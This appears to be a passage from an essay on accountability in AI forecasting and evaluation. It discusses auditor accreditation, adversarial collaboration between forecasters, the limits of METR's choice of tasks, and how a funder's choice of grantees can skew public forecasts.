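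METR reviews AI developers, but no comparable organization regularly reviews METR or other forecasting groups. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI safety audits, a nonprofit that could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of checking only what the company asks. Forecasting groups could easily adopt the second idea, which would let reviewers object to a survey's questions as well as its statistics.

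In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. Each side has a reason to notice when the other proposes a slanted question or a method that favors its own view, so this is the only kind of review discussed here that regularly covers a study's wording before the study begins. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in its project with forecasters who disagree about AI.

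titotal and Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, did something similar informally. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He also agreed to drop one argument from the model's documentation, after titotal showed that it pointed the opposite way if it was valid at all. titotal later withdrew his claim that the documentation had left out an important parameter. Neither changed his mind about the model as a whole, but each corrected mistakes that the other had found.

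Collaborators can still overlook the same assumption. If one expects human-level AI in 2028 and the other in 2035, neither is likely to object to a question that assumes it will arrive by 2040. A funder that picks both people also decides how much they disagree.

### Why none of this corrects the choice of questions or grantees

METR's mistake changed recent time horizons by up to 20%, but METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The decision to test mainly software tasks therefore affects the headline number far more than the mistake did, and rerunning the code can't undo it. METR's published margins of error cover chance variation in which tasks it included, but not the kinds of work it never tested. METR is open about this limit. Witkin acknowledges this but still objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR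 timed are a small, biased sample of its own peers.

Bias in the choice of grantees is even harder to correct. In the earlier example, a foundation funds only the five groups predicting 2035. Those groups could preregister every study, publish all their code, and review one another's work sincerely. The public would still get careful forecasts from only one side of the debate, and each safeguard would make that side look more reliable than the other, which couldn't afford the same checks.

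Someone other than the funder would have to fund the missing forecasters or choose them, as the assessors' pooled fund would do. A single funder could also set aside money for outside reviews. One percent of Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI would be about $227,000, enough for 22 detailed reviews at $10,000 each. Someone other than the funder would need to choose the reviewers, who would ideally be people whose applications the funder had turned down.
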